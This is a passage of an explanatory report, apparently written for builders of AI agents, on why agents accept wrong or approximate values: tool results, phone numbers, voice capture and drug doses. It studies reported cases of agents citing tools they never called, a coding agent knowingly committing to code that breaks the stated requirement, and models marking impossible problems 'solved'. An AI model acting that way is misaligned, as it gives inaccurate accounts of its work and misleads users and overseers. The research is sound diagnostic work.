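- Grok-4.3 and Grok-4.1 Fast
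- GPT-5.4 Mini
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5
- DeepSeek V4 Flash
- GLM-4.7 Flash
- two Gemma 4 models
- eight models from the Qwen family
- two Llama 3.1 models

The Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models are old, dating from 2024, and the two Claude models are from 2025.

| Model | Made no valid tool call | Ignored the result | Used the result correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 11.8% | 1.7% | 86.3% |
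| Qwen3.6-27B | 19.9% | 0.7% | 79.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.6% | 4.4% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 14.2% | 5.5% | 79.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.2% | 11.2% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6% | 30.4% | 47.3% |

In the few remaining cases, the model added invented details to the tool's result. Every model except the two Llama models ignored the result in fewer than 6% of the traps. Failing to call the tool was more common, at 12% to 29%. For builders, getting the agent to look up the value therefore matters more than stopping it from overriding the result.

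The finance prompt told models to quote the tool's values exactly and never substitute remembered ones, but the median model (excluding Llama) still ignored 12.24% of results in finance, compared with 0.68% in cybersecurity, measured by the fixed rule alone. Soni suggests that familiar share prices and company values compete with the tool's figures, but the test can't show where a wrong value came from.

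The true rate of near misses could be higher or lower than these figures. The fixed rule can mark a correct answer wrong because it is worded differently, and it counts an empty answer as ignoring the result. But the two judging models had instructions to accept "reasonable rounding", which would be an error in any value with a tolerance of zero.

Two other models, glm-4-9b and Mistral-7B, never made a working tool call, although a software fault may have contributed in Mistral's case. In several answers, they still gave plausible values and named a tool as the source. Builders should therefore check the log of tool calls, because an agent can cite a tool without having used it.

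A model can also override a correct result with its own reasoning. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied small open-weight models that solve mathematics problems by writing and running code. In one problem, the model reasoned that the answer was 18, its program returned the correct answer, 17, and the model still answered 18. Such cases made up at least 15% of the errors for every model and problem set in the study.

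Training a model to always prefer the tool would create the opposite problem, because the model would also accept the tool's wrong answers. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested models with deliberately corrupted tool results. On questions the models could answer correctly without help, they adopted the corrupted answer 56.4% of the time when it came from a search tool and 33.5% when it came from a program.

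## Why agents accept a value that is only close

The delivery company's agent needed the phone number of a patient's clinic but dialled the number of a clinic with the same name in the next town. Perhaps nobody had told the agent that the number must belong to the patient's own clinic. Perhaps it saw that the address was wrong but accepted the clinic because its name matched. Its training may have rewarded giving some number over giving none, or it may have had no sign that the number was wrong. A builder needs to know which explanation applies, because a clearer prompt helps an agent that lacked the requirement but does little for one that can't detect its mistake.

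### The requirement was never stated

People leave out much of what they want because they expect the listener to fill it in. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on 205 such requests in a simulated iPhone. In one, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so they can each listen to a podcast with one earbud. The user doesn't mention that the phone's sound balance is 0.85, far to the right, which would leave one listener with a much quieter earbud. The agent has to work out for itself that the balance matters. To pass, it has to combine the stereo channels, set the balance between 0.45 and 0.55, and leave the podcast playing.

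The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every criterion in 48.3% of the scenarios. The rate should be higher in ordinary use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed, and the agents couldn't ask the user anything. Many of the failures were still avoidable. In runs that met only some of the criteria, agents commonly acted on the initial state without looking for context they could have found.

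Agents often don't ask for missing information, even when they can. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) gave models questions that lacked necessary context, such as which person or thing the question was about. The models sometimes asked for clarification. But of the 471 answers they attempted, about half were wrong, and only 27 (5.7%) first stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context.

In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced the task description with "xxxx" when agents were partway through a job, and told them they could ask a question instead of acting. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol asked for the task in 63.3% of its responses in a simulated science lab, but in only 18.7% in a simulated household and 5.4% in an online shop. Otherwise, it carried on without the task description.

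GPT-5.6-Sol was much more likely to carry on when the next step looked obvious. In the household, it acted in 99.7% of responses when the situation suggested a particular step, such as putting down an object it had just carried to a shelf, but in 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or a destination. An agent with a phone number in its search results and a dialling tool has a similarly obvious next step, which is to dial the number.

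If agents accept a close value because the prompt leaves out a requirement, stating the requirement should help. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on problems such as scheduling a meeting or choosing an apartment for a group. The model had to act, ask about a missing preference or goal, or propose relaxing a constraint that made the problem impossible. With the original prompts, GPT-6 Astra's responses were fully correct on 50.79% of 2,160 tasks. When the prompt spelled out what each response had to contain, the figure rose to 94.40%.

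Most of that gain came from how Astra formatted its answers. It chose the right kind of next step on 92.59% of the tasks before the change and 94.58% after it. In a larger set, it correctly proposed relaxing a constraint in all 720 cases that called for it, but every response failed because one required field was missing or empty. The original prompts hadn't described that field consistently. The jump from 51% to 94% is therefore weak evidence of better judgement, but the advice to spell out the fields is sound, because a program that reads tool calls can be just as strict.

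In a different comparison, which is relevant to judgement, Li and colleagues built 540 pairs of tasks that looked alike but called for different decisions. The correct decision was to act in one task and to ask or relax a constraint in the other. Astra made both decisions correctly in 76.67% of the pairs with the original prompts and in 98.33% with explicit ones.

### When stating the requirement isn't enough

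An agent can fail to act on a requirement even when the task states it. Liu and colleagues trained several open-weight models on recordings of agents doing tasks. As training went on, the models gave less weight to the task description and more to their current observations. One model, told to put two cellphones in a safe, restated the task correctly and then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

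A model might also accept a value just beyond a limit because it reads the limit loosely. People often use round numbers loosely, so "300 mg" may mean roughly 300, while "305 mg" suggests that somebody measured. In a relevant test, described in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 12 models engineering problems about a loaded steel beam or a spinning disk. In some, the stated load would make the beam collapse or the stated speed would make the disk burst, so part of the requested answer didn't exist. The model had to fill in the answers and mark the whole problem "solved" or "cannot solve".

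If the printed numbers were rounded, a beam overloaded by up to 3% might have been safe, but rounding couldn't plausibly explain an overload of 10% or more. Yang and Wang therefore reran 40 beam problems with a note that the data were exact and a rule about the beam's middle support. Of the 20 impossible problems, Claude Opus 5 rejected none without these additions and five with them. Gemini 3.8 Flash went from one to three. Both increases are small enough to be due to chance. Reading the problems loosely may explain some of the acceptances, but most continued after the new wording ruled out that reading.

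One model, Claude Fable 5.1, did seem to apply its own tolerance. On a set of beams with closely spaced overloads, it accepted all six that were 0.03% beyond collapse and rejected all six that were 0.1% beyond it, although it could calculate the limit more finely than that. It also accepted some larger overloads in other sets, so a builder can't assume a fixed cutoff.

### The agent settles for a weaker requirement

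The economist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* in the 1950s for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. Wang and Zhang apply the term to agents that write software in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026). In *specification satisficing*, an agent considers a choice that meets a stated requirement, then commits to one that doesn't, for a reason it finds acceptable. The reason must rest on something the task doesn't say.

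The main example involves cattrs, a software library that converts raw data into structured records. The task was to write a function that uses new data to fix any fields that fail to convert, "while preserving structured fields", meaning the ones that had already converted. The agent, running on DeepSeek V4 Flash, first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, which was correct. But that would have lost an error message the agent wanted to keep, though the task didn't ask for it. The agent switched to merging all the new data into the record, which can overwrite fields that were already right. In its reasoning, it called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The code failed two of 69 tests, so the task counted as failed. In a patient's record where only the address had failed to convert, the same code could replace a correct phone number.

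Wang and Zhang sort the agents' reasons into four types. The right-hand column gives invented examples of what each type might look like when an exact value is required.

| Type of reason | What the agent concludes | Example with an exact value |
|---|---|---|
| Intended reinterpretation | The requirement can be read another way, and the choice meets that reading | "Within 6%" could mean 6% of the banded dose, so 209 mg is allowed |
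| Narrowed scope | Some cases that the requirement covers won't arise | No two patients will share a name, so the date of birth needn't match |
| Lowered standard | A weaker version is good enough | The first six digits of the tariff code are right, which will do |
| Perceived conflict | The requirement clashes with another one, so it can give way | The caller is in a hurry, so confirming the number can wait |

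Having the agent review its own work barely helped. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks, an agent running on GPT-5.6-Luna completed 44.25% without review. Wang and Zhang tried three established review methods: having the model criticise and revise its output, check it against a list of requirements, or write and run a program to verify it. The best result was 46.24%. They argue that an agent reviewing its choice still has the reason that made the choice seem acceptable, so it accepts the choice again.

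The paper's own method, SATISFIX, starts just before the agent writes any code. The agent receives a request, presented as coming from the task's maintainers, to identify where it concluded that a requirement could be handled differently. It lists each requirement, its choice and its reason, as if advising on a revision of the task. It then learns from a second message that the maintainers didn't send the first one and that the task hasn't changed. Finally, it lists alternatives to each choice, checks them against the original wording, and decides again. With this method, the agent completed 50.22% of the tasks, or about 57 tasks instead of 50.

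Each figure is an average of four runs, and scores varied by roughly two to four points between runs, so the gain over no review is fairly secure but the lead over the best review method is less so. The gain also appeared with two other models on DeepSWE and with all five models tested on another set of programming tasks. The advisor role seems to matter most. When Wang and Zhang asked for the same information directly, the agent scored the same as it did without review, although they ran that comparison only once.

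It is less clear that satisficing caused the failures. GPT-5.6-Luna reported satisficing choices in 61 of the 113 tasks and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 105, but anyone asked to list departures from a specification will tend to find some. These counts include cases where the agent was still undecided, and reporting a choice doesn't show that the finished code would have broken the requirement. On tasks where DeepSeek reported three or more such choices, it did worse with SATISFIX (44.4%) than without it (54.2%).

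In the beam and disk problems, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave 74 answers that accepted an impossible load or speed. Of these, 29 fitted a changed version of the problem. For beams, the usual change was to use the stronger of two sections where standard theory requires the weaker one, which made the impossible load possible. On the solvable problems, the models followed the standard theory. This is close to an intended reinterpretation, but of a quantity rather than a software feature.

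Satisficing can't explain a slip, such as copying 555-0143 as 555-0134. The agent didn't weigh the two numbers and choose the wrong one, so it has no reason to report, and asking for its reasons won't reveal the error. Wang and Zhang's method is more promising where the agent makes a judgement, such as whether a search result is the right clinic or which tariff heading a van belongs under, though nobody has yet shown that it works there.

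### Answering pays better than holding back

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing scores better even when p is tiny. This is the central argument of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which OpenAI researchers and a colleague from Georgia Tech posted in September 2025. Developers use such scores to choose data, training methods and models, so models keep guessing.

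The later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example. On a test of obscure facts, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three-quarters of its answers wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

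A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points, guessing is worthwhile only when

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L > 0, which means p > L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With 3 points the threshold is 75%, and with 9 it is 90%.

The threshold is much higher for the delivery company in the earlier example, where a wrong phone number did $267 of harm on average and having a staff member find the right one cost $3.05. With those costs, the agent should dial a number from an old email only if the number is at least 98.9% likely to be right, which corresponds to a penalty of about 87 points. An agent trained on tests without a penalty has learned to act as if the threshold were zero.

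Results conflict on whether models hold back more when they are told of a larger penalty for errors. Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule in the prompt to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four declined more questions as the penalty rose, but they still answered so many that, at penalties of 3 and 9, each would have scored higher by never answering.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that raising the penalty for wrong answers made little difference to how models behaved. They gave 11 leading models questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, with penalties from 1 to 100. The models typically declined fewer than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. The two studies used different questions and mostly different models, which may explain why their results differ. Neither study found models that decline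 to answer as often as the stated penalties require.

The penalty works better in training than in the prompt, at least for small models. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems with a 10-point penalty, wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the model also declined about a third of the problems. Another small model, trained on logic puzzles with a penalty of 20, stopped answering altogether.

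An agent that declines to answer more often isn't necessarily weighing the stakes. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested small open-weight models with a stated threshold of 75%. Adding one line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of abstentions from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the wording. Yang and Wang got mixed results when they added a 9-point penalty and a reminder that declining was allowed. Claude Opus 4.8 went from rejecting 5 of 18 impossible disks to rejecting all 18, without rejecting any that were possible, but Claude Haiku 5.5 declined 16 of 20 beam problems that had valid answers.

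The best objection to the incentive explanation is that models differ too much in how often they guess. Kalai and colleagues found that most popular tests reward guessing, yet OpenAI released both o4-mini, which answered nearly every question, and GPT-5-mini, which often declined to answer. A developer can evidently produce a model that often declines, even though this lowers its score on those tests.

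The argument is also weaker for agents than for chatbots. An agent with access to the patient's record scores better by opening it than by guessing, even on a test that doesn't penalise wrong answers. Incentives to guess matter most when the record is empty, the search fails or each lookup takes time or money. An agent that has never seen such cases in testing may still fill in a number.

### The agent can't tell, or can tell and accepts anyway

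Models give only weak signals that an answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, answers with a hedge, such as "probably" or "I think", were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge. A builder who rejected only the hedged answers would therefore miss most of the errors.

An agent may be unable to tell that an identifier is mistyped until it compares the number with the patient's record. Similarly, a voice agent that mishears a digit can't recover the correct digit from the transcript, no matter how strongly its prompt demands exactness.

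In other cases, the agent's own answer shows the mistake. Yang and Wang describe a problem that states a load factor of 2.211 for a beam that collapses at 1.701. Opus 5 wrote that the load exceeded the collapse load, gave a value for the leftover bending moment anyway, and marked the problem "solved". Software that read only the mark would have passed the value on. When Yang and Wang asked three models that had accepted overloaded beams to calculate the collapse load separately, the models' typical errors were at most 0.014%, about 700 times smaller than a 10% overload, so poor arithmetic isn't the reason they accepted the beams.

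The models' answers depended heavily on how Yang and Wang asked the question. On a new set of problems, Opus 5 accepted 21 of 40 impossible designs when it had to give a full answer. When asked only whether the beam or disk could reach the stated load or speed, it rejected all 40 and wrongly rejected none of the possible ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 6 of 20 impossible beams in full answers and none when asked the narrower question. The narrower question came in a separate conversation, so the results show that the models were able to spot the problem but don't prove that they had spotted it while writing their full answers.

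Yang and Wang thought Opus 5 might be accepting impossible beams to keep its valid answers, because marking a problem "cannot solve" also discarded three quantities it could calculate. If so, it should have rejected fewer beams when the problem asked for more valid quantities. Instead, it rejected 18 of 20 with three valid quantities and 14 of 20 with none. A Python tool didn't help. Opus 5 accepted an impossible design in 28 replies with the tool available, and in 22 of them its own code had printed a limit below the stated load or speed.

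Newer models do much better on these problems. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs they received, including some only 0.01% beyond the limit, and accepted all 70 possible ones. But models can calculate the limits in these problems from the data given, whereas they can't calculate whose number a phone number is.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked inside a model for the same mismatch. The model, gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a grid of squares. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to estimate from the model's internal activity where it was and whether it had the key. They also estimated from its choices how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is the value that the model gave up by not taking the best action under its own estimated belief:

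gap = (expected value of the best action) − (expected value of the action taken)

Over 3,194 moves, the gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned, in units that have no meaning outside the experiment. The gap remained after reasoning even on moves where every probe was correct about the model's situation. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction but chose that direction anyway.

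Some of the gap may be measurement error, because the estimated values predicted only 45.2% of the model's moves on positions held out from the fitting. Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that the gap doesn't identify the cause of any particular failure. A small model in a grid also differs greatly from an agent filling in customs forms. Still, the gap and the beams together give reason to test the conclusion "the agent couldn't tell" before relying on it.

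### Telling the causes apart in a given agent

A builder can collect cases in which the agent accepted a wrong value, then rerun each one with a single change. For the clinic's phone number, the changes might be these:

| Change | Result that points to a cause |
|---|---|
| State that the number must match the clinic's address in the patient's record | The agent now rejects the number: the requirement was missing |
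| Before it dials, have the agent list any requirement it plans to handle differently, and why | It reports that the same name is good enough: it settled for a weaker requirement |
| Allow "not found" as a result and, in a separate run, state a high cost for a wrong call | It holds back only when the cost is high: it is weighing the stakes. It holds back as soon as "not found" is allowed: the task had given it no way to decline |
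| In a new conversation with the same documents, ask only whether this is the patient's clinic | It answers no: it can detect the error but doesn't act on it. It answers yes: it can't detect the error from those documents |

The same agent can show more than one of these results. Opus 5 sometimes changed the beam problem to make it solvable. When the wording ruled out such changes, it still usually marked the problem "solved", often after writing that the load was impossible.

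The reruns should include correct numbers, because an agent that rejects everything would pass all four tests. They should also include a version with an added sentence unrelated to exactness, since Moon's models changed their behaviour so much in response to one line.

An agent's written reasons are useful clues to why it accepted a value, but not proof. In the grid experiment, the model's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through its reasoning. When the model stated a decision in its reasoning, it usually did so hundreds of tokens after that point. An agent may therefore write some of its reasons for accepting a value after it has already settled on it.

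Small differences between runs mean little. Given the same instructions, Opus 5 rejected 3 of 20 impossible beams one day and none of them the next. Someone building an agent should rerun the original version alongside each changed one instead of comparing new results with last week's.

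## Phone numbers and other identifiers

An agent that takes down a phone number from a caller can read it back, and the caller can correct it if the agent misheard. The agent can't check a number this way when it comes from a search or from the model's memory.

### Looking up a number

In August 2026, a woman messaged a Spanish engineer named Fernando on WhatsApp to demand a refund from an online pharmacy. Google's Gemini Flash model had given her his number as the pharmacy's. According to La Nación's *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono*, published that November, Fernando received at least eight such messages and calls by October. One person asked where to bring a car for cleaning, and another wanted a used mountain bike. Most of the enquiries he could trace came from Gemini Flash, but ChatGPT had also given his number to a man looking for work as a cook.

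One woman's message asked about a treatment for menopause symptoms and arrived with her name and photo. An agent could have sent the same details without her ever seeing the number.

Meta's WhatsApp assistant made the same kind of mistake in 2025, when a user in Britain asked for a train company's contact details and got a private person's number. The OECD's incident record, *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025), has an AI-generated summary, but a researcher quoted by La Nación also mentions such a case.

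Sometimes the requested number doesn't exist. Gemini gave out an Israeli software engineer's number as the WhatsApp contact for PayBox, a payment app. OKdiario's *Fallo de seguridad inaudito de ChatGPT y Gemini*, which describes an investigation by MIT Technology Review, notes that PayBox had no customer service on WhatsApp. Gemini should have answered that there was no such number, but models that have learned to always give some answer are bad at saying so.

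The wrong number can also belong to another business. RNZ's *Timaru cafe inundated with calls after AI tool lists phone number* (2026) describes a New Zealand café that got 15 to 20 calls a day from people trying to reach the local hospital, including one who wanted to confirm an appointment. Searching Google for "Timaru Hospital" brought up the correct number, but searching for "Timaru Hospital phone number" brought up the café's. A builder who tested only the shorter search would have missed the error. The staff took a couple of weeks to work out what was happening. When a model repeats the same wrong number, all the misdirected calls go to one phone instead of being spread among many strangers, as misdialed calls are.

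It isn't clear where these numbers come from. Andrew Lensen, a lecturer in AI, told RNZ that the café and the hospital might appear near each other on a local website, so that the model paired the hospital's name with the café's number. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, suspects that Fernando's number appears on real business websites and that the chatbots copy it from there. Fernando has had the number only since 2021 and thinks a business may have had it before him. Google calls the answers hallucinations, meaning that the model made them up. José Hernández-Orallo, an AI researcher at Cambridge and Valencia, agrees, because Fernando's number came up for several unrelated businesses. He adds that a model inventing numbers may produce some more often than others, just as people do.

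A Google search for Fernando's number finds nothing, which counts against Petrini's explanation. But two companies' models gave out the same number, which would be a strange coincidence if each had invented it. Hernández-Orallo suggests asking a model 10,000 questions about services and counting how often each number comes up. That would show whether the model favours Fernando's number, but it wouldn't explain why.

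The remedy depends on the cause. If the model invents numbers, it helps to require that every number appear on a page the agent has opened. If the model pairs a real number with the wrong name, the agent also has to check that the number on the page belongs to the right business. Either rule might have worked in Timaru, because the AI summary linked to official pages where people could find the hospital's number.

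Neither rule is enough against fraudsters who plant fake customer-service numbers online, because the agent may copy the number exactly from a source that is wrong.

These incidents show that assistants give out strangers' numbers, but not how often, because nobody counted the correct answers. They also involve consumer chatbots, not agents with access to a company's own records.

### Taking a value down from a caller

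*Tau-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) measured much more precisely how well voice agents take down what people tell them, isolating this step in 200 short phone calls. In each call, the agent calls somebody back about a record with a missing field, asks for the value, logs what it heard and submits the record once. A language model with a synthetic voice plays the person on the other end.

That person is unusually helpful. They spell accurately when asked, and they correct any errors when the agent does a *read-back*, which means repeating a captured value to its source so that the source can confirm or correct it. But they never volunteer information, so the agent has to ask.

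The 200 tasks cover ten types of value, with ten easy and ten hard values of each type. For example, hard names are rarer, and hard codes are longer or easier to confuse. For every task, a program compares the value in the database with the correct one character by character, and any difference counts as an error.

Each agent made every call under three conditions. One was a regular line, and another added background noise, muffling and gaps in the audio. In the third, the person interrupted, murmured while the agent was talking and restarted sentences. Ray and Barres counted a task as a robust success only if the agent got the value exactly right in all three conditions.

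The tests covered Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, and OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 at its lowest and highest reasoning settings. Robust success ranged from 14% for Gemini to 41% for Grok. A text agent given the same tasks passed all 200, so the instructions were clear and the required formats weren't the obstacle. Two people reviewed 90 of the failed calls and attributed 81 failures to the agent and two to the simulated caller. The most common cause was transcription error.

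| Type of value | Robust success |
|---|---|
| Dates | 60% |
| Phone numbers | 47% |
| Times | 43% |
| People's names | 30% |
| Codes, such as vehicle identification numbers | 25% |
| Properties | 18% |
| Addresses | 10% |
| Email addresses | 8% |
| Coined names | 3% |
| Medications | 2% |

The 47% for phone numbers is how often agents got all three numbers right, so their accuracy on individual numbers could be higher. If the three calls were independent and equally hard, an agent that took down 78% of numbers correctly would get all three right about 47% of the time (0.78³). A 22% error rate would still be far too high for a company that uses the numbers to ring patients.

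Dates and phone numbers probably did best because they follow strict numeric formats. A phone agent only has to tell ten digits apart, but a drug name it doesn't know could be almost any string of letters. The medication names all came from a standard list that the agents never saw. A hospital's agent could check what it heard against the hospital's own drug list, which should help, but the experiment didn't include this. Some of the codes contained check digits, which are computed from the other characters and would let software reject many misheard codes. Each percentage pools 60 results, so 2% is a single success.

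### Told to be exact, and still wrong

The prompt for these calls told the agents that the record had to be exactly correct and that they must never guess, so the failures can't be blamed on an unstated requirement. The prompt also suggested checking letter by letter when they were unsure, but left them to decide when and how.

On the first attempt, OpenAI's model at its highest reasoning setting misheard 69% of the values, Gemini 65% and Grok 42%. The OpenAI model and Gemini could partly tell when they might be wrong. They asked for a spelling or read the value back for about two-thirds of the values they had misheard and half of those they had heard correctly. Grok checked nearly every value.

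Checking usually didn't fix the error. Of the wrong values that each agent checked, the OpenAI model corrected 27%, Gemini 37% and Grok 24%. Ray and Barres report that agents often insisted on the wrong value or replaced it with an invented one, even though the caller was ready to correct them.

Out of 100 values, the OpenAI model heard about 31 correctly. It checked about 46 of the other 69 and corrected about 12 of those. Grok checked almost every value but corrected slightly fewer, about 9 or 10. Its lead came mainly from hearing 58 values correctly in the first place.

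Agents recovered 35% of wrong values when they both read the value back and asked for a spelling, compared with 26% when they only read it back, 24% when they only asked for a spelling, and 10% when they did neither. But the agents chose when to check, so the values that got both checks may have differed from the rest.

All the systems made more effort with hard and unfamiliar values, but only Grok made more effort on a noisy line. None made more effort with the caller voice it understood worst, although success on a regular line varied by 15 to 28 percentage points between a system's best and worst voices. An agent that makes more effort only when it detects uncertainty will therefore fail to do so for some of the callers who most need it.

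The callers' own habits mattered less. Ray and Barres found no detectable effect on success when callers said "zed" for Z, grouped digits unusually or corrected themselves halfway through a spelling. When callers mispronounced a value, the agents asked for spellings more often and the calls took 26 seconds longer, but the success rate barely changed.

### Making the read-back compulsory

Ray and Barres repeated all the calls with a prompt that set out a procedure. The agent had to ask for the value, have the caller spell it or read it back, correct any mistake, get confirmation, and only then submit the record. For a phone number, that might go like this:

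1. The agent asks for the number, and the caller says 555-0143.
2. The agent reads back "five, five, five, zero, one, three, four".
3. The caller says that the last two digits are four, three.
4. The agent reads back the whole corrected number.
5. The caller confirms it, and the agent saves it.

The procedure raised robust success by 14 to 31 points, depending on the system, and added 21 to 28 seconds to each call. Both prompts demanded an exact record and banned guessing, but with the procedure the agent no longer decided whether a value needed checking. This is strong evidence that builders should write prompts that specify the steps of a check as well as the required accuracy.

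The extra time costs much less than a wrong number that leads to a breach of privacy. At the labour cost of $36.57 an hour used earlier, 28 seconds cost about 28 cents. If a wrong phone number does $267 of harm on average, as in the invented example, the procedure pays for itself if it prevents one wrong number in about 940 calls.

Even with the procedure, robust success reached only 37% to 54%. On a regular line, agents got 87% of easy values and 71% of hard ones right. More reasoning didn't reliably help. Moving the OpenAI model from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting raised robust success from 15% to 20% with the original prompt but lowered it from 45.5% to 38.5% with the procedure.

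Success on one call also doesn't reliably predict success on the next. Ray and Barres ran the OpenAI model three times at its highest setting, on a regular line with the procedure. It passed 74.5% to 77% of the 200 tasks in each run, but passed only 103 of them in all three.

These results may overstate how well read-backs work in real calls, because the simulated caller received the agent's words as text rather than audio. An agent that writes a code correctly can still say it wrong. A separate check of the agents' audio found a clear defect, such as a mispronounced or missing word, in 2% to 4% of their utterances.

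In *EVA-Bench*, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) tested 12 systems in 213 simulated calls to an airline, a healthcare employer's human resources service and a technical support desk. When the systems misspoke, the most common problem was an error in an identifier such as a confirmation code. They swapped or dropped characters, or said ones that sounded similar. A caller hearing a code for the first time can't tell that it is wrong.

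A caller who supplied the value may notice if the agent reads it back wrong, but they could then "correct" a record that was already right. Sending the value by text message or email as well would avoid the problem, if the agent has the right number or address.

### Several values in one call

Most real calls involve more than one value. When Ray and Barres gave agents three missing fields, the agents got about 75% of the individual values right but all three right in only 53% of the calls. That is a little better than the 42% expected if errors were independent, perhaps because some calls were easier than others.

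For agents already using the compulsory procedure, checking each field before moving on to the next, with a chance to retry, raised the share of fully correct calls from 64% to 82% across the tasks with two or three fields. Ray and Barres introduced the checks and retries together, so they can't say how much each contributed.

This works best when the software has something to compare the answer with. If a patient gives a date of birth to prove who they are, the company can check it against the record and ask again if it doesn't match. It can't do this with a new phone number, because the number isn't on record yet.

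But a comparison with the record can also keep a call from progressing. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) tested voice agents on 278 customer-service tasks, such as exchanging an order or changing a flight. The agents completed 26% to 38% of the tasks under realistic conditions, with noise, varied accents and interruptions, and 31% to 51% on a clear line. GPT-5 completed 85% in text.

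In a review of 91 failed calls, authentication was the main obstacle. Agents couldn't get callers' names and email addresses right, so they couldn't open the accounts. The prompt told them to ask callers to spell these out letter by letter, and to ask again if authentication failed, but they misheard even the spelled-out names and addresses. Agents also made many reasoning errors, which caused some of the failures.

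A failed login is frustrating, but it is safer than saving a wrong phone number because the failure is obvious during the call and the agent can transfer the caller to a person. If the agent lets the caller in because the name is "close enough", the error is harder to notice and may breach someone's privacy.

Callers with some accents may be locked out more often than others. In the retail tasks, varied accents lowered xAI's success rate from 48% to 30% but Google's only from 45% to 44%. When Bogavelli and colleagues tested a French accent, systems that first convert speech to text lost about 10 points on average, while the three that process speech directly showed no significant loss of accuracy. All of xAI's and Google's agents in the retail test process speech directly, so the type of system doesn't explain xAI's larger drop. The two studies used different models, accents and tasks, and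 both used synthetic voices. A builder should test an agent with recordings of people who sound like its callers.

### Why an accurate transcript can contain a useless number

Developers usually judge speech recognition by its *word error rate*, which compares a transcript with what the speaker said:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken

If a transcript of a 130-word recording leaves out one "the", its word error rate is 1/130, or about 0.8%. Getting one digit wrong in a phone number spoken digit by digit gives the same error rate, but makes the phone number useless.

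For *VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues, 2026), 85 people recorded 300 passages of workplace speech containing 1,482 values, such as order codes, phone numbers, amounts and web addresses. The researchers ran 19 speech recognition systems on the recordings and counted how many values somebody could recover exactly from each transcript. They allowed harmless differences in format, so "212 555 0104" passed without its hyphens, but a changed digit failed.

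AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro had the lowest word error rate, 4.3%, but ranked twelfth on exact values, with 84.5% correct. OpenAI's gpt-live-transcribe had a word error rate of 5.9% but got 91.8% of the values right. A developer choosing between these two by word error rate would pick the worse one for taking down order codes.

Across all 19 systems, the rankings by word error rate and by exact values recovered barely agreed. The correlation was −0.28, where −1 would mean that systems with fewer word errors always recovered more values. An earlier version of the study, which covered 12 systems and counted word errors more strictly, found −0.73, which is fairly strong agreement, so the figure depends on the method. The direct comparison between AssemblyAI and OpenAI is more useful to a builder than either correlation.

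Bogavelli and colleagues found that accuracy on important values was closely associated with task completion. Among the seven systems that converted speech to text first, those that correctly transcribed fewer than 70% of names, codes and similar values completed 37% of the tasks on average, compared with 60% for the others. With only seven systems, other differences between them could explain part of that gap.

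The recordings in VoiceCodeBench contained about five values each, and even the best systems got every value right in only 68.7% of recordings. The speakers were dictating carefully, which should have made the task easier than a phone call. But unlike an agent, the systems couldn't ask anyone to repeat or spell a value.

The average also hides large differences between types of value. The systems recovered 93.7% of numbers, dates, amounts and measurements and 87.3% of identifiers such as order codes and account numbers, but the median system got only 63.1% of email addresses and 46.8% of web addresses. A builder therefore needs the score for the types of value the agent will take down. The score also counts every error equally, so mistaking "500 mg" for "500 micrograms" lowers it as much as getting one letter of a colleague's name wrong.

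## Drug doses

An agent often has to calculate a dose, not just copy it as it would a phone number, and an error at any step carries through to the dose given. Some of these errors do not affect the patient, but others multiply the dose by ten.

### From the order to the syringe

A doctor orders dipyrone, a painkiller, for a child who weighs 10 kg. The order is for 10 mg per kilogram. The bottle contains 50 ml, with 1.25 g of the drug in every 5 ml. How many millilitres should the nurse give? Levin, Orkaby and colleagues (2025), in *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?*, put this question to nurses and language models. The answer takes three steps:

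1. Dose: 10 kg × 10 mg/kg = 100 mg
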